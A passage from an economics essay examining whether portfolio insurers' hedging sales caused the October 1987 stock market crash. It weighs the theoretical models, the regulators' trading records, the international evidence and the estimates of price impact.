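Whether the price jumps depends on how other investors interpret a price of $90. If they knew that the insurers had caused the fall, they would see a bargain and buy many more shares than at $98. Total demand would then rise steadily as the price fell, so the price would not jump.

According to the article *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, Gennotte and Leland found that insurance on 5 per cent of the market could set off a 30 per cent decline if other investors knew nothing of the insurers' plans, but only a 1 per cent decline if they were fully aware of them. Leland's Foresight review also describes this difference, reporting that buyers who know a sale is forced reduce its effect on the price by almost 99 per cent. The two economists calculated these numbers from examples with chosen values, not from market measurements. They built the model to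 explain how modest sales could cause a crash like that of 1987, so the resemblance between the 30 per cent figure and the actual fall is not very surprising. The contrast between hidden and known hedging is more informative because it comes from changing only one assumption.

Pritsker's simulations gave a similar result. When all the value investors had the same information, the variance of the price rose sharply once hedging approached a critical level. Near that level, a small increase in hedging multiplied the variance about 3,000 times. When some of the investors had to infer values from prices, the variance rose sharply at a much lower level of hedging.

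Leland also gives a real example from a year after the crash, when the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in one day. That was about four times what he estimates portfolio insurers had sold on 19 October, yet the price hardly moved. Everyone knew who was selling and that the reason was privatisation, not bad news about the company. This fits his theory, but it also fits Grossman's, because buyers had notice of the sale and could get their money ready. It was also a single planned sale, whereas portfolio insurers keep selling for as long as prices fall.

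The two theories differ more clearly in what should happen after the crash. In Grossman's model, the price recovers once the temporary pressure is over. In Gennotte and Leland's, it can stay low until investors realise that there was no bad news. Leland argues that the slow recovery after October 1987 supports his and Gennotte's model, but it would equally support the view that shares had been too expensive before the crash.

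Both theories imply that insurers should announce their trades, and some tried to. Leland O'Brien Rubinstein's broker, Kidder Peabody, used "sunshine trading", telling other traders in advance that it would bring a large order to the floor at a set time. This gave buyers time to prepare and let them know that the seller had no inside knowledge. Grossman notes that Kidder Peabody could not announce its trades fully because doing so might have broken exchange rules against prearranged trades.

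Grossman wanted to go further and have exchanges display anonymous totals of the orders that customers had already committed to place if prices fell. Announcing a trade an hour ahead helps with that trade, but this display would show the orders that would follow a fall of 5 or 10 per cent while there was still time to raise money. He thought disclosure should be voluntary, because compulsory disclosure would also expose investors who had paid for research, and they would then do less of it. Disclosure is a possible remedy for AI agents that share a trading rule, for the same reasons.

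### Purchases mistaken for good news

Portfolio insurers also buy when prices rise, and other investors can misread that too. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) models a market in which a dealer sets the price and learns from the orders that arrive. Some buyers have good news about the share, while others are insurers who buy only because the price has gone up. If the dealer underestimates the number of insurers, he mistakes their purchases for a sign of good news and sets the price too high. The price falls when he learns how many of the buyers were insurers.

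In a made-up example, a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal chances, so the dealer starts with a price of $100. The dealer believes that a day of net buying is twice as likely if the share is worth $110 as it is if the share is worth $90. After three such days, the odds are eight to one in favour of $110, and the dealer has raised the price to $107.80.

But suppose so many of the buyers are insurers that net buying is likely either way, with a 90 per cent chance if the share is worth $110 and a 70 per cent chance if it is worth $90. After three days of buying, the odds that the share is worth $110 are then only about two to one, and the right price is $103.60. When the dealer discovers how many insurers there are, the price drops by about 4 per cent, without anyone having to sell a share first and without any news about the company.

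In this account, the mistake comes before the crash and the fall corrects it, which could explain why prices did not bounce straight back. But this account could explain only part of the long rise in share prices, because the market had been climbing since 1982, when hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

Fischer Black, whose option formula the insurers used, also thought that investors had misjudged one another. *An Equilibrium Model of the Crash* (Black, 1988) starts from the idea that a rise in share prices usually lowers the return that buyers can expect afterwards. Black argues that this effect had become stronger as more investors came to take more risk when they were richer and less when they were poorer, the attitude behind portfolio insurance. Investors did not notice how common the attitude had become, so they expected too high a return and paid too much. When they realised their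 mistake on 19 October, prices fell until expected returns were attractive again.

Black considers this consistent with formal portfolio insurance's small part in the day's trading, since the insurers' sales were mainly a sign of what other investors wanted. His theory is difficult to test because, as he acknowledges, neither expected returns nor their response to prices can be observed.

### Models in which insurance does little harm

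Other economists have found much smaller effects, and even opposite ones. In *Portfolio Insurance and Financial Market Equilibrium*, Brennan and Schwartz (1989) begin with a market where a single investor, who weighs risk against return in the usual way, sets all prices. They then give part of the wealth to a second investor who follows a portfolio insurance strategy, and calculate how much prices change. Frey and Stremme compare these results with those of their own model. The table gives volatility with hedging as a multiple of volatility without it, at a share price of 100.

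| Hedgers' share of the market | Brennan and Schwartz | Frey and Stremme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 5 per cent | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 10 per cent | 1.05 | 1.19 |

The ordinary investors have the same attitude to risk in both models, but they form expectations differently. In Brennan and Schwartz's model, they care only about what shares will be worth at the end, which they learn about from news. If hedging lowers today's price, their estimate of the final value stays the same, so they see a bargain and buy. In Frey and Stremme's model, they expect the next price to be today's price plus or minus some percentage. If hedging lowers the price by 5 per cent, they expect future prices to be 5 per cent lower too, so shares look no cheaper than before.

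Even so, the effects Frey and Stremme find are much smaller than a crash. With 5 per cent of the market hedged, volatility rises by 9 per cent, for example from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent. They also limit the amount of hedging so that the price can never jump. A crash requires something more, such as investors who become so worried that they hardly buy at all, as may happen in Gennotte and Leland's model.

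*A General Equilibrium Model of Portfolio Insurance* (Basak, 1995) finds that portfolio insurance lowers both the market's volatility and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. The model works out everyone's decisions and all prices together, and it treats insurers as people who choose the best plan for themselves, including how much to consume along the way. One possible reason for the result is that insurers can protect their floor partly by spending less, so they do not have to rely entirely on selling shares.

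But not all general-equilibrium models give this result. Grossman and Zhou (1996), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Portfolio Insurance*, find that insurance raises volatility, particularly in bad times. Portfolio insurers then sell to everyone else, who will buy only if today's price falls enough to raise the expected return on shares. *An Equilibrium Theory of Excess Volatility and Mean Reversion* also derives seemingly excessive volatility from investors' demand for insurance, in a market of rational investors.

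Whether a model predicts a large or small effect depends mainly on what it assumes other investors conclude when the price falls. If their estimate of what shares are worth stays the same, they buy, which keeps price impact low and the feedback gain well below one. If they lower their estimate along with the price, they hold back and the gain can approach one. In Grossman's 1987 model, investors who judge the value correctly also need money at hand. The assumption about what investors conclude does not explain why Basak's model disagrees with Grossman and Zhou's about the direction of the effect, since neither relies on investors mistaking insurers' sales for bad news.

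The small-effect models are therefore consistent with Gennotte and Leland, who also found that insurance has little effect when everyone understands it. The disagreement is about which assumption fits October 1987. Traders could guess roughly how much selling was due but could not tell which orders came from insurers. The real market lay between the two extremes, so neither the 30 per cent nor the 1 per cent figure applies directly.

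### How a cascade can happen in a single drop

The arithmetic at the start of this section describes a fall in rounds, but traders who understand it will not wait for each round. Suppose news lowers a $100 share by 5 per cent and the feedback gain is 0.5. In rounds, the price would fall to $95, then $92.50, then $91.25, and end at $90. A trader who can work this out has no reason to pay $95 for a share that will soon cost $90. Buyers lower their bids, holders try to sell first, and the price goes more or less directly to $90. The insurers then have to make all the sales their models require for a 10 per cent fall, having had no chance to make any on the way down.

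The total fall is the same in both cases because time does not appear in the formula. Shiller describes the theories of Grossman and Leland as related to the cascade theory but more sophisticated, with the cascade's successive stages combined into one. Black similarly writes that by the morning of 19 October, some people had added up the assets under portfolio insurance and realised that many sell orders would arrive that day.

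The finding that known hedging does little harm still holds when investors learn of the hedging early enough. Investors who learn of the insurers' plans months ahead can keep money free, and they can recognise the sales as hedging when they come. Traders who work out the plans over a weekend have little time to raise money, and the quickest way for them to profit is to sell before the insurers do. Their sales can even push the price below $90 if they overestimate how much the insurers have left to sell. Those who sold early to buy back later will eventually support the price, but perhaps only after the insurers have sold at the bottom.

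Anticipation also makes the cascade theory harder to test. In the step-by-step version, insurers' sales and price falls should follow each other closely. If traders act on what they expect, prices can fall before the insurers sell, or in hours when the insurers sell very little. A close match in the trading records would therefore support the step-by-step version, but a poor match would be evidence only against that version, not against a cascade driven by anticipation.

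## Did prices fall when and where the insurers sold?

If sales by portfolio insurers drove the crash, prices should have fallen most in the hours when the insurers sold most, and in the shares and countries that their sales could affect. Regulators and economists looked for these patterns in 1988 and 1989. Much of what they found is evidence against a cascade that passed step by step between the futures and share markets, but it is weaker evidence against one in which traders acted on sales they expected.

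The official reports disagreed. In *Testimony of David S. Ruder*, Ruder (1988) told Congress that the SEC's staff thought no single factor explained the crash, but that large, rapid sales of shares and futures by institutions were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines". The staff of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), rejected the cascade theory in their *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) and attributed the selling to "a massive change in investors' perceptions". *The October Crash* (Santoni, 1988) reports that a committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose members included Myron Scholes, co-author of the Black-Scholes option formula, agreed with the CFTC.

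The futures regulator and the futures exchange thus played down the role of futures, while the stock market regulator stressed it. This is a reason to look at the evidence behind their conclusions, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

### Twenty per cent or forty?

Reports seem to differ even on the insurers' share of trading. The Brady Commission, in a passage that Shiller quotes, counted about 34,500 futures contracts sold by insurers on Monday 19 October, more than 40 per cent of the volume. The CFTC counted 32,700 contracts sold by institutional hedgers and put this at 20 per cent.

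The two counts are close, but the commission left floor traders out of its total and the CFTC included them. Suppose an insurer sells a contract to a floor trader, who sells it to another floor trader, who sells it to an index arbitrageur. The insurer made one of the three sales, or the only sale if the floor traders' sales are left out. So the commission's percentage is the better guide to which outside investors were pushing prices down.

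The reports' figures also depended on who counted as an insurer. Of the 32,700 contracts the CFTC counted, firms had reported about 25,800, or 16 per cent of all trading, as portfolio insurance. CFTC staff found the rest by searching for institutional accounts that probably followed similar strategies. An early official estimate of 12 to 24 per cent was also a share of all futures sales.

Selling was much heavier at certain times than the daily averages suggest. According to Ruder, insurers and index arbitrageurs together accounted for more than 40 per cent of trading in S&P 500 shares between 1 and 2 p.m. on Monday, and for more than 60 per cent in three ten-minute periods within that hour. But insurers would have sold heavily in any crash, so evidence that they made this one worse should at least show that prices fell faster when they sold more.

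### Matching sales with price falls

The CFTC and the SEC jointly surveyed 16 firms that did most of the arbitrage and insurance trading, and the CFTC's staff sorted the trades into half-hour periods. On Friday 16 October, hedgers sold the most futures, about 1,600 contracts, between 2 and 2.30 p.m. Share prices recovered everything in that half hour that they had lost in the previous one. On Monday, hedgers sold throughout the day, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices. The largest seller at Monday's opening was a mutual fund group, not an insurer. It sold 17.5 million shares in the first half hour, which was a third of all trading and nearly three times as many as the index arbitrageurs sold.

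Half an hour is long enough for the market to fall several per cent. The CFTC's staff chose that interval because the firms had mostly reported when they entered their orders, which on such busy days could be long before the orders were executed.

Dean Furbush, an economist at the SEC, compared program trading with price changes over five-minute periods. Program trading means buying or selling a whole basket of shares at once, and it includes index arbitrage and insurers' direct sales of shares. In *Program Trading in Context*, Furbush (1991) recalls that he found no systematic tendency for prices to fall more when insurers or other program traders sold more heavily. The SEC released his study only in May 1989, after months of negotiation over its wording. The Wall Street Journal observed that his conclusions appeared to put the SEC's economists in conflict with the staff who had written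 the agency's report on the crash. Furbush thought that report relied mainly on the facts that program trading was heavy and prices fell a lot on 19 October.

In the Econlib article, he adds that between 1 and 4 p.m. on Monday, above-average price changes tended to come when index arbitrage was below average. He compares arbitrageurs to firefighters, who are at every fire but don't start it, and whose absence lets it spread. The comparison suits arbitrageurs because they buy in one market what they sell in the other, but it doesn't suit portfolio insurers, who only sell on a falling day.

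The answer also depends on which price is used. The table compares the CFTC's figures for program sales on Monday afternoon with half-hourly prices from the SEC's report, as reproduced in Fortune. Most of the sales in the last column were probably portfolio insurance, which made up nearly 40 million of the 51.7 million shares in that category over the whole day.

| Half hour beginning | Change in S&P 500 (points) | Change in S&P 500 futures (points) | Shares sold by index arbitrageurs (millions) | Shares sold in other programs (millions) |
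|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.00 | −5.4 | −2.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 12.30 | −2.7 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.00 | −1.5 | −19.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 1.30 | −8.7 | −8.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 2.00 | −2.0 | +6.0 | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| 2.30 | −1.1 | −7.0 | 2 or less | 2.2 |
| 3.00 | −8.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 3.30 | −10.4 | −7.0 | 2 or less | 6.5 |

The timing of program sales matches falls in the share index poorly, but falls in futures prices much better. Program traders sold 11 million shares between 1 and 1.30 p.m., when the index lost only 1.5 points, and fewer than 9 million in the last half hour, when it lost 10.4. Futures lost 27 points between 1 and 2 p.m., the hour of heaviest program selling. From 1 p.m. to 4 p.m. the index and the futures fell by similar amounts, 32 and 35 points, but most of the index's fall came later.

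Fortune gives two reasons why share prices could lag. Before the rush, many investors had left orders to buy at set prices, and specialists matched the new sell orders with these old bids. The machines that printed orders on the exchange floor were also up to 75 minutes behind. Published share prices therefore stayed too high for a while. Option traders seem to have known this, since option prices that day implied a much lower index. Comparing sales with share prices in the same five minutes may miss an effect that took an hour to appear.

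The table does not show that the sales caused the fall in futures either. The rumour of a trading halt reached traders at 1.09 p.m., in the same half hour as the 19-point drop.

### Was there a discount to set off the cascade?

In the cascade theory, index arbitrageurs sell shares because futures have become too cheap. To test whether futures were cheap, the CFTC's staff built an index of the most actively traded shares in the S&P 500. Each had traded in at least 90 per cent of the day's five-minute periods, so few of the index's prices were out of date. At 10 a.m. on Monday, futures stood 10 to 12 points below the published index but almost level with the new one. The staff concluded that the cascade's trigger was absent that morning, and thought it improbable that sophisticated brokers had sold huge amounts of shares in response to an illusory discount.

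Their own figures make it look less improbable. Arbitrageurs sold 13.7 million shares in the first hour on Monday, more than in any other hour that day. The Brady Commission described how the false discount had misled many of them into selling.

From about 1.30 p.m. the discount was large on either index, and after 2 p.m. there was much less index arbitrage. Santoni, who says arbitrage had virtually ended by about 1.30 p.m., regards this as a serious difficulty for the cascade theory. With so little arbitrage, the insurers' futures sales could hardly have lowered share prices through it, yet the S&P 500 lost another 22 points between 2 p.m. and the close. A week later, on 26 October, the index fell 8 per cent, although the surveyed firms reported no index arbitrage that day and institutional hedgers bought almost as many futures as they sold.

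These facts rule out arbitrage as the only channel. But insurers also sold shares directly, and the SEC's staff thought that the futures discount itself hurt share prices. Ruder describes an "overhang", in which the low futures price discouraged institutions from buying shares and specialists from risking their capital. If so, futures sales would have affected share prices even when the link between the markets was broken, and counts of arbitrage trades would miss the effect. This explanation is harder to test than the original chain of sales, because the discount is supposed to hurt share prices whether or not arbitrageurs act on it.

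### The search for a loop

Santoni, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tested the cascade theory using only price data. In a cascade, a fall in futures prices should tend to follow an earlier one, and a fall in share prices should help predict the next fall in futures. If prices already reflect everything traders know, futures prices should instead move unpredictably from one minute to the next.

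He used minute-by-minute prices for 16, 19 and 20 October. Changes in the futures price were unrelated to earlier changes, except in the first 90 minutes of Monday, when a fall was more likely to be followed by a rise. He found only half of the loop, because past futures prices helped to predict the share index but past values of the index did not help to predict futures prices.

When the share index rose or fell, it tended to keep moving in the same direction for a few minutes, as the cascade theory predicts, but Santoni had a simpler explanation. If bad news makes three equally priced shares each worth 10 per cent less, and their next trades come one minute apart, an index of the three drops from 100 to 96.7, then 93.3, then 90. Each fall seems to lead to the next, although all three come from the same piece of news.

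Fortune points out that clerks may have recorded share trades late on such a busy day, so a fall in shares that came before a fall in futures could appear in the data to have come after it. He still accepts Santoni's result because nobody has shown that the delays were bad enough to reverse it.

The short time span seems a greater weakness. Santoni's tests of one market against the other covered only the previous two to five minutes, but many insurers ran their models once a day or at other intervals. Much of their selling on Monday was a response to the previous week's fall. If falling prices led to more selling only hours later or after a weekend, his tests would not detect the link. They would also miss a cascade that traders had foreseen, because the price would then fall in a single drop instead of a series of smaller ones.

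Santoni also doubted that professional managers would sell without regard to price. At about 1.30 p.m. on Monday, the futures discount was 15 points, so one contract sold for $7,500 less than the equivalent shares. Interviews by the CFTC's staff suggest that he was right about some insurers and wrong about others. One pension fund stopped selling futures around noon because they looked too cheap, although its model still required sales. Another firm sold as many futures as the exchange allowed it to. Many insurers sold less than their plans required, which suggests that their selling was not fully automatic. But a few managers who kept to their models could still sell a great deal, and three firms made most of the insurers' futures sales that day.

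### Shares inside and outside the index

All shares on the New York Stock Exchange faced the same economic news on Monday 19 October, but index arbitrage and many basket sales involved only the shares in an index. *Order Imbalances and Stock Price Movements on October 19 and 20, 1987* (Blume, MacKinlay and Terker, 1989) found that S&P 500 shares fell seven percentage points more that day than the exchange's other shares, and almost made up the difference in the first hour on Tuesday. Prices also fell more where sell orders exceeded buy orders by a wider margin.

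The S&P 500 lost about 20 per cent on Monday, so the gap was about a third of the index's fall. Bad news about large companies could explain the gap, but hardly why it disappeared within an hour of trading. Temporary selling pressure explains both. This is probably the best evidence that how institutions sold made a difference, and it does not depend on matching trades with prices minute by minute.

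The comparison does not single out portfolio insurance, however. The S&P 500 consists mostly of large companies whose shares are easy to sell, and mutual funds or foreign investors in need of cash may well have sold those first. Tuesday's first hour was also an odd time to measure from, because some specialists opened their stocks at prices that soon fell back. The seven points could also understate the effect of institutional selling, because they leave out anything that lowered all shares alike, such as buyers staying away when they saw the futures discount.

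The CFTC's staff argued that a fall caused by trading methods should have reversed, and that this one mostly did not. The Dow was only 55 points higher on 26 October than at the close on 19 October, and it ended the year at 1,940, about where it had started. Blume and his colleagues' result shows that part of the fall reversed quickly. The rest could have lasted because shares had been overpriced before the crash, or because investors mistook forced sales for bad news, as in Gennotte and Leland's model.

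Fortune cites a study by Seyhun of more than 6,000 firms, which found that managers bought unusually large amounts of their own companies' shares in October 1987 and sold unusually little. Managers might be expected to recognise bad news about their own firms, so their trading suggests that companies' prospects had not collapsed. However, they have no special knowledge of interest rates or of how much return investors in general will demand.

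Fortune also compares the futures price at Monday's close, 201.50, with the level of the index when the contract expired on 18 December, 249.16. Someone who bought at the close and held the contract until it expired would have gained 24 per cent. Fortune calculates that in normal conditions the futures price would be wrong by that much about once in three years, and concludes that futures were not drastically out of line. An error that rare, on the day when people suspect that insurers pushed futures too low, looks more like evidence for that suspicion than against it. But he based his estimate of normal conditions on the calmer months before the crash, and the error would seem less unusual by the standards of the turbulent weeks that followed.

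### Crashes in countries without insurers

Other countries' markets crashed too, although hardly anyone there used program trading. Santoni gives these falls for the week from 16 to 23 October, which includes the US recovery:

| Country | Fall in share prices (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| United States | 13 |
| Germany | 12 |
| Japan | 12 |
| France | 10 |

Fortune summarises a 1988 study in which Roll compared 22 national markets. All 22 fell in October 1987, which had not happened in any other month since the start of 1981. Roll found no significant relationship between the size of a country's fall and whether it had index futures or options, and the US market fell less than those of other countries. He concluded that each market had responded in its usual way to a worldwide fall.

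A market can crash without any portfolio insurers of its own. But the foreign crashes are independent evidence only if the US crash did not cause them. If investors in London and Tokyo sold because US shares had collapsed, Roll would have found no link between local trading methods and the crashes, even if insurers had caused the entire US fall.

The order of events partly supports this reply. According to Ruder, the SEC's staff found that US markets mostly led foreign ones. Tokyo lost only 2.5 per cent on Monday, before New York opened, but almost 17 per cent over Monday and Tuesday together, so most of its fall came after New York's. The evidence from London is less clear. The market there was already down 10 per cent at midday on Monday, before the worst of the US selling, but its investors had already seen New York's record loss on Friday. Because the exchanges open at different hours,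 each can seem to follow another. Fortune's own objection is that Roll doesn't say what news could have made investors all over the world change their minds so sharply at once.

Foreign investors could also have worsened the crashes in their own markets by selling after losses without following a formula. This is plausible because about a tenth of the institutions and a tenth of the wealthy individuals in Shiller's survey had a policy of selling this way. But he surveyed Americans, so this is only a guess about London or Tokyo.

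### What investors remembered

Shiller sent his questionnaire right after the crash and received answers from 605 individual and 284 institutional investors. He asked how important various news stories had been to them on the day of the crash, and left space for stories he had not listed. No individuals and only three institutions mentioned the takeover tax bill that the Brady Commission had named as a trigger. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had talked or thought about the 1929 crash in the few days before 19 October.

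Shiller believes that many people sold because the previous week's falls made them wonder whether the next great crash had arrived. This is also a feedback loop, but most of the people in it did not use portfolio insurance. If he is right, prices could fall steeply at times when insurers sold little, as Furbush and the CFTC's staff observed, and in countries that had no insurers. However, people's memories of why they sold are not very reliable, particularly after a week of news about 1929. The tax bill could also have mattered even if few investors knew about it, since a few specialists in takeover shares could have started the selling and everyone else could have reacted to the prices.

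### What better records could settle

More exact trading times could show whether Santoni had the order of share and futures trades right, and whether insurers sold just before futures fell or just after. Researchers could then say with more confidence whether a loop ran from minute to minute through index arbitrage. Existing evidence already makes such a loop unlikely for Monday's last two hours.

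Trading records do not contain people's reasons for selling or waiting, so exact trade times would not show how much the insurers' expected sales mattered. They also would not show how far prices would have fallen without the insurers. Estimating that requires knowing how much a sale of a given size moves prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who studied five crashes, argue that sales that look small can move prices a great deal.

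## Were the insurers' sales large enough to explain the crash?

On Monday 19 October 1987, portfolio insurers sold shares and futures worth about 0.2 per cent of the US stock market, and the market lost more than 20 per cent of its value. Economists on both sides accept figures close to these, but they disagree about whether sales that small can lower prices that much. The answer depends on price impact, the fall in prices for each one per cent of shares sold.

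### The case that the sales were too small

Leland and Rubinstein (1988), in *Comments on the Market Crash*, expressed this doubt using the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors add to their shares when the price falls by one per cent. If prices had to fall by 20 per cent before investors would buy an extra 0.2 per cent of all shares, the elasticity was 0.2/20, or 0.01. They called this "virtually zero" and found it hard to believe of a market reputed to be one of the most liquid in the world. Price impact is one divided by the elasticity, so it would have had to be 100.

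Merton Miller, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a similar argument in 1991. He wrote that no study supported the idea that prices had to fall by about 30 per cent for investors to absorb 1 or 2 per cent more shares. His figures imply a price impact of 15 to 30, which is lower than 100 because he allowed for much larger sales, but still far higher than economists had measured.

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) explains that most of the measurements came from single companies. For example, when a company joins the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares, and economists can measure how much the price rises. They inferred a price impact of at most 1 from such events. Studies of large trades by institutions suggest a figure closer to 10, which is still a tenth of what Leland and Rubinstein's arithmetic requires.

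Theory also suggested that the insurers' sales would have a small effect on prices. Investors expect to earn perhaps 5 to 7 per cent a year more on shares than on safe assets, as a reward for bearing the risk of the whole market. Someone who takes on a small part of that risk for a few days should accept a much smaller reward.

But the market as a whole lacks the close substitutes that a single company's shares have. An investor who thinks General Motors is slightly cheap can sell Ford to buy it. To buy the whole market, investors have to bring in money from bonds or cash, and they may want a much lower price before they do. The argument also rules out only the claim that the insurers caused the entire fall. If other causes produced half of it, the insurers' sales needed to move prices only half as much.

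Leland and Rubinstein concluded that if a few large sellers did cause the crash, as the Brady Commission believed, economists would have to reject the standard model of how investors set prices. They would need models in which only a limited number of investors can value shares and act at any one time. Leland's later model with Gennotte is broadly of this kind.

### Measuring sales against the pace of trading

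Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that economists have extrapolated wrongly from single companies' shares to the whole market. The usual method assumes that selling a given fraction of a day's trading volume has a similar effect on prices in both. In their theory, the effect is much larger in the whole market, where trading is busier.

They measure time by the arrival of "bets" instead of by the clock. A bet is one independent decision to buy or sell, even if the investor carries it out through many orders. Their benchmark is a $40 stock near the bottom of the S&P 500, with a daily volume of a million shares and a daily volatility of 2 per cent. A new bet arrives about every four minutes in that stock, and about every second in the whole US market at the trading volumes of around 2010.

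The theory derives these speeds from trading activity, W, which is daily dollar volume multiplied by daily volatility. If γ bets arrive each day and a typical bet carries a dollar risk of a, then W = γa. The theory assumes that the risk of a typical bet over the time until the next one arrives, a/√γ, is the same number of dollars in every market. So a is proportional to √γ, which makes W proportional to γ^(3/2) and γ proportional to W^(2/3). The whole market has 6,750 times the dollar volume of the benchmark share and half its volatility, so its trading activity is 3,375 times as great and its bets arrive 225 times as fast.

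Selling 5 per cent of one day's volume in the whole market is then roughly like selling 5 per cent of a day's volume in the benchmark share on 225 days in a row. Prices move less between bets in the faster market, which offsets part of the difference. After both adjustments, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers the price of the benchmark share by 1.25 per cent and the whole market by about 9.4 per cent.

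Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that trading 1 per cent of a day's volume in the benchmark share moves its price by 0.05 per cent. They base this on more than 400,000 "portfolio transition" orders in US shares between 2001 and 2005. When a pension fund moves money from one manager to another, a specialist firm sells the old holdings and buys the new ones. The decision to change managers usually has little to do with news about the companies, so researchers can treat the price change as an effect of the order.

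For 1987, they count $10.48 billion of futures and $3.27 billion of shares, a total of $13.75 billion. They describe this as four days' sales, from Thursday 15 to Tuesday 20 October, although the futures part equals the Brady Commission's total for five days, including Wednesday. A normal day's trading in futures and New York shares came to $20.57 billion, so the insurers sold about 67 per cent of one day's combined volume. The calculation is roughly

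0.05 × 9.25 × 0.592 × 66.8 = 18.3 per cent.

The first number is the effect of selling 1 per cent of a day's volume in the benchmark share. The second is the cube root of the ratio of the market's dollar volume to that share's, adjusted for inflation. The third allows for the market's lower volatility, which was 1.35 per cent a day, and the last is the percentage of a day's volume that the insurers sold. Compounding the fall reduces it to 16.77 per cent.

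That is the highest of their main estimates. The lowest is 11.87 per cent, and the result depends on how many earlier months they use to measure normal volume and volatility. If they subtract the insurers' purchases, the range is 9.71 to 13.78 per cent. The Dow fell 32 per cent from Wednesday morning to its low on Tuesday. The insurers' sales made up 0.63 per cent of the market's value, so with a price impact of 1 they would have lowered prices by only that percentage.

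Kyle and Obizhaeva consider their result consistent with a "dominant role" for the insurers, but even their highest estimate accounts for only about half of the fall. They suggest that bad news and the breakdown of trading systems explain the rest.

### How the formula does in other crashes

They applied the same formula to four other episodes in which the size of the sales later became public.

| Episode | Sales as a percentage of a normal day's volume | Actual fall (per cent) | Fall predicted from the pace of trading | Fall if price impact is 1 |
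|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by investors who had borrowed to buy shares, October 1929 | 265 | 25 | 46.43 | 1.36 |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67 | 32 | 16.77 | 0.63 |
| Futures sales by the investor George Soros, 22 October 1987 | 2.3 | 22 | 6.27 | 0.01 |
| Futures sales by the French bank Société Générale, January 2008 | 28 | 9.44 | 10.79 | 0.43 |
| The "flash crash" in US shares, May 2010 | 1.5 | 5.12 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

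The predictions are much closer to the actual falls than the predictions in the last column are, but they range from almost twice the actual fall in 1929 to about an eighth of the actual fall in 2010.

The best match is the sale by Société Générale, which found that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up €50 billion of share index futures. The bank sold them over three days. It argued that its trades had little effect on prices because they never exceeded 8 per cent of turnover on any futures exchange, and it pointed out that markets where it sold nothing fell about as far. Roll had used a similar argument about 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva reply in both cases that closely linked markets fall together. But the bank was selling while share prices were falling worldwide, so part of the fall would probably have happened without it, and the match may be partly luck.

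They attribute the two large underestimates to speed. In 2010 the seller took about 20 minutes to sell an order of a size that had previously taken five or six hours. Prices recovered quickly in 2010 and on 22 October 1987, as they would if the sellers had simply sold too fast. But adjusting the prediction for speed is very rough. Selling in 2010 was about 15 times as fast as usual, and multiplying the predicted fall by 15 gives 9 per cent, well above the actual 5 per cent. Speed is also a less convincing explanation for the half of the main 1987 crash that the prediction missed, because most of the fall in that crash had not reversed by the end of the year.

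They suggest that the 1929 fall was smaller than predicted because bankers spread the sales over several weeks, buyers had kept money ready, and the market was less integrated than it later became. They calculate that if it had consisted of 125 separate markets of equal size, the effect of the sales would have been a fifth as large. That would lower the predicted fall from 46 to about 12 per cent, with the actual fall between the two. The prediction therefore depends heavily on what one counts as a single market.

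The 1987 estimate depends even more on the assumption that price changes are proportional to the size of a sale. Selling four times as much then lowers the price four times as far, rather than twice as far as under the square-root rule that other researchers and practitioners use. Kyle and Obizhaeva report in an appendix that their method gives a fall of 1.3 per cent for 1987 with a square-root rule, so measuring time by bets is not enough to explain the crash.

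The transition orders do not show conclusively which rule is right. The square-root rule fits orders in individual shares somewhat better overall, but the proportional rule fits the largest one per cent of orders in the most active shares slightly better. The insurers' sales were far outside the range of sizes in these orders. Based on the pattern in the transition orders, a bet that large should occur about once in 600 years, yet Kyle and Obizhaeva found two others at least as extreme, in 1929 and 2008. They acknowledge that transition orders may not represent large trades in general.

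Their formula also gives almost no role to why people sell or what buyers know about the sale, both of which are decisive in Gennotte and Leland's model. The Japanese government's sale of NTT shares suggests that more matters than the size and pace of a sale.

### A middle estimate

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates the effect of money flows on the market as a whole, rather than extrapolating from single companies. To separate this effect from that of general news, it uses changes in the trading of particular large investors. It finds that investing an extra $1 in shares raises the market's total value by about $5, a price impact of 5.

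Their explanation is that many institutions have little freedom to buy when shares become cheap. Suppose a fund must always keep 80 per cent of its money in shares and the rest in bonds. It starts with $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, it has $72 of shares in a total of $92, and 80 per cent of $92 is $73.60. So the fund buys $1.60 of shares, which increases its holding by about 2 per cent. If all investors followed this rule, they would buy one per cent more shares only after prices had fallen by almost 5 per cent.

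With a price impact of 5, the insurers' $13.75 billion of sales would have lowered prices by about 3 per cent. That figure may be too low for October 1987, because the estimate is for ordinary flows of money, and price impact was probably higher in a week when dealers were short of capital and orders were delayed.

More recent work also casts doubt on the high elasticities the sceptics assumed. Davis, Kargar and Li (2024), in *Why is Asset Demand Inelastic?*, report that measured elasticities are about a thousand times lower than classic models predict. One reason they give is that a fall in price predicts higher returns less strongly than those models assume, so investors have less reason to buy. This weakens Leland and Rubinstein's premise more than their conclusion, because a price impact of 5 still leaves most of the crash unexplained.

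### What the three estimates imply

The choice between these estimates greatly affects the result of the feedback formula. The formula uses price impact and the amount that insurers sell for each one per cent fall. Insurers actually sold $13.75 billion during a fall of 32 per cent, or about $0.43 billion for each one per cent. By the Brady Commission's lower estimate, their models required sales of $12 billion after a 10 per cent fall, or $1.2 billion for each one per cent. The gains below are only illustrative because they assume that the pace of selling and price impact are constant.

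| Basis of the estimate | Price impact | Gain at the actual pace of selling | Gain at the pace the models called for |
|---|---|---|---|
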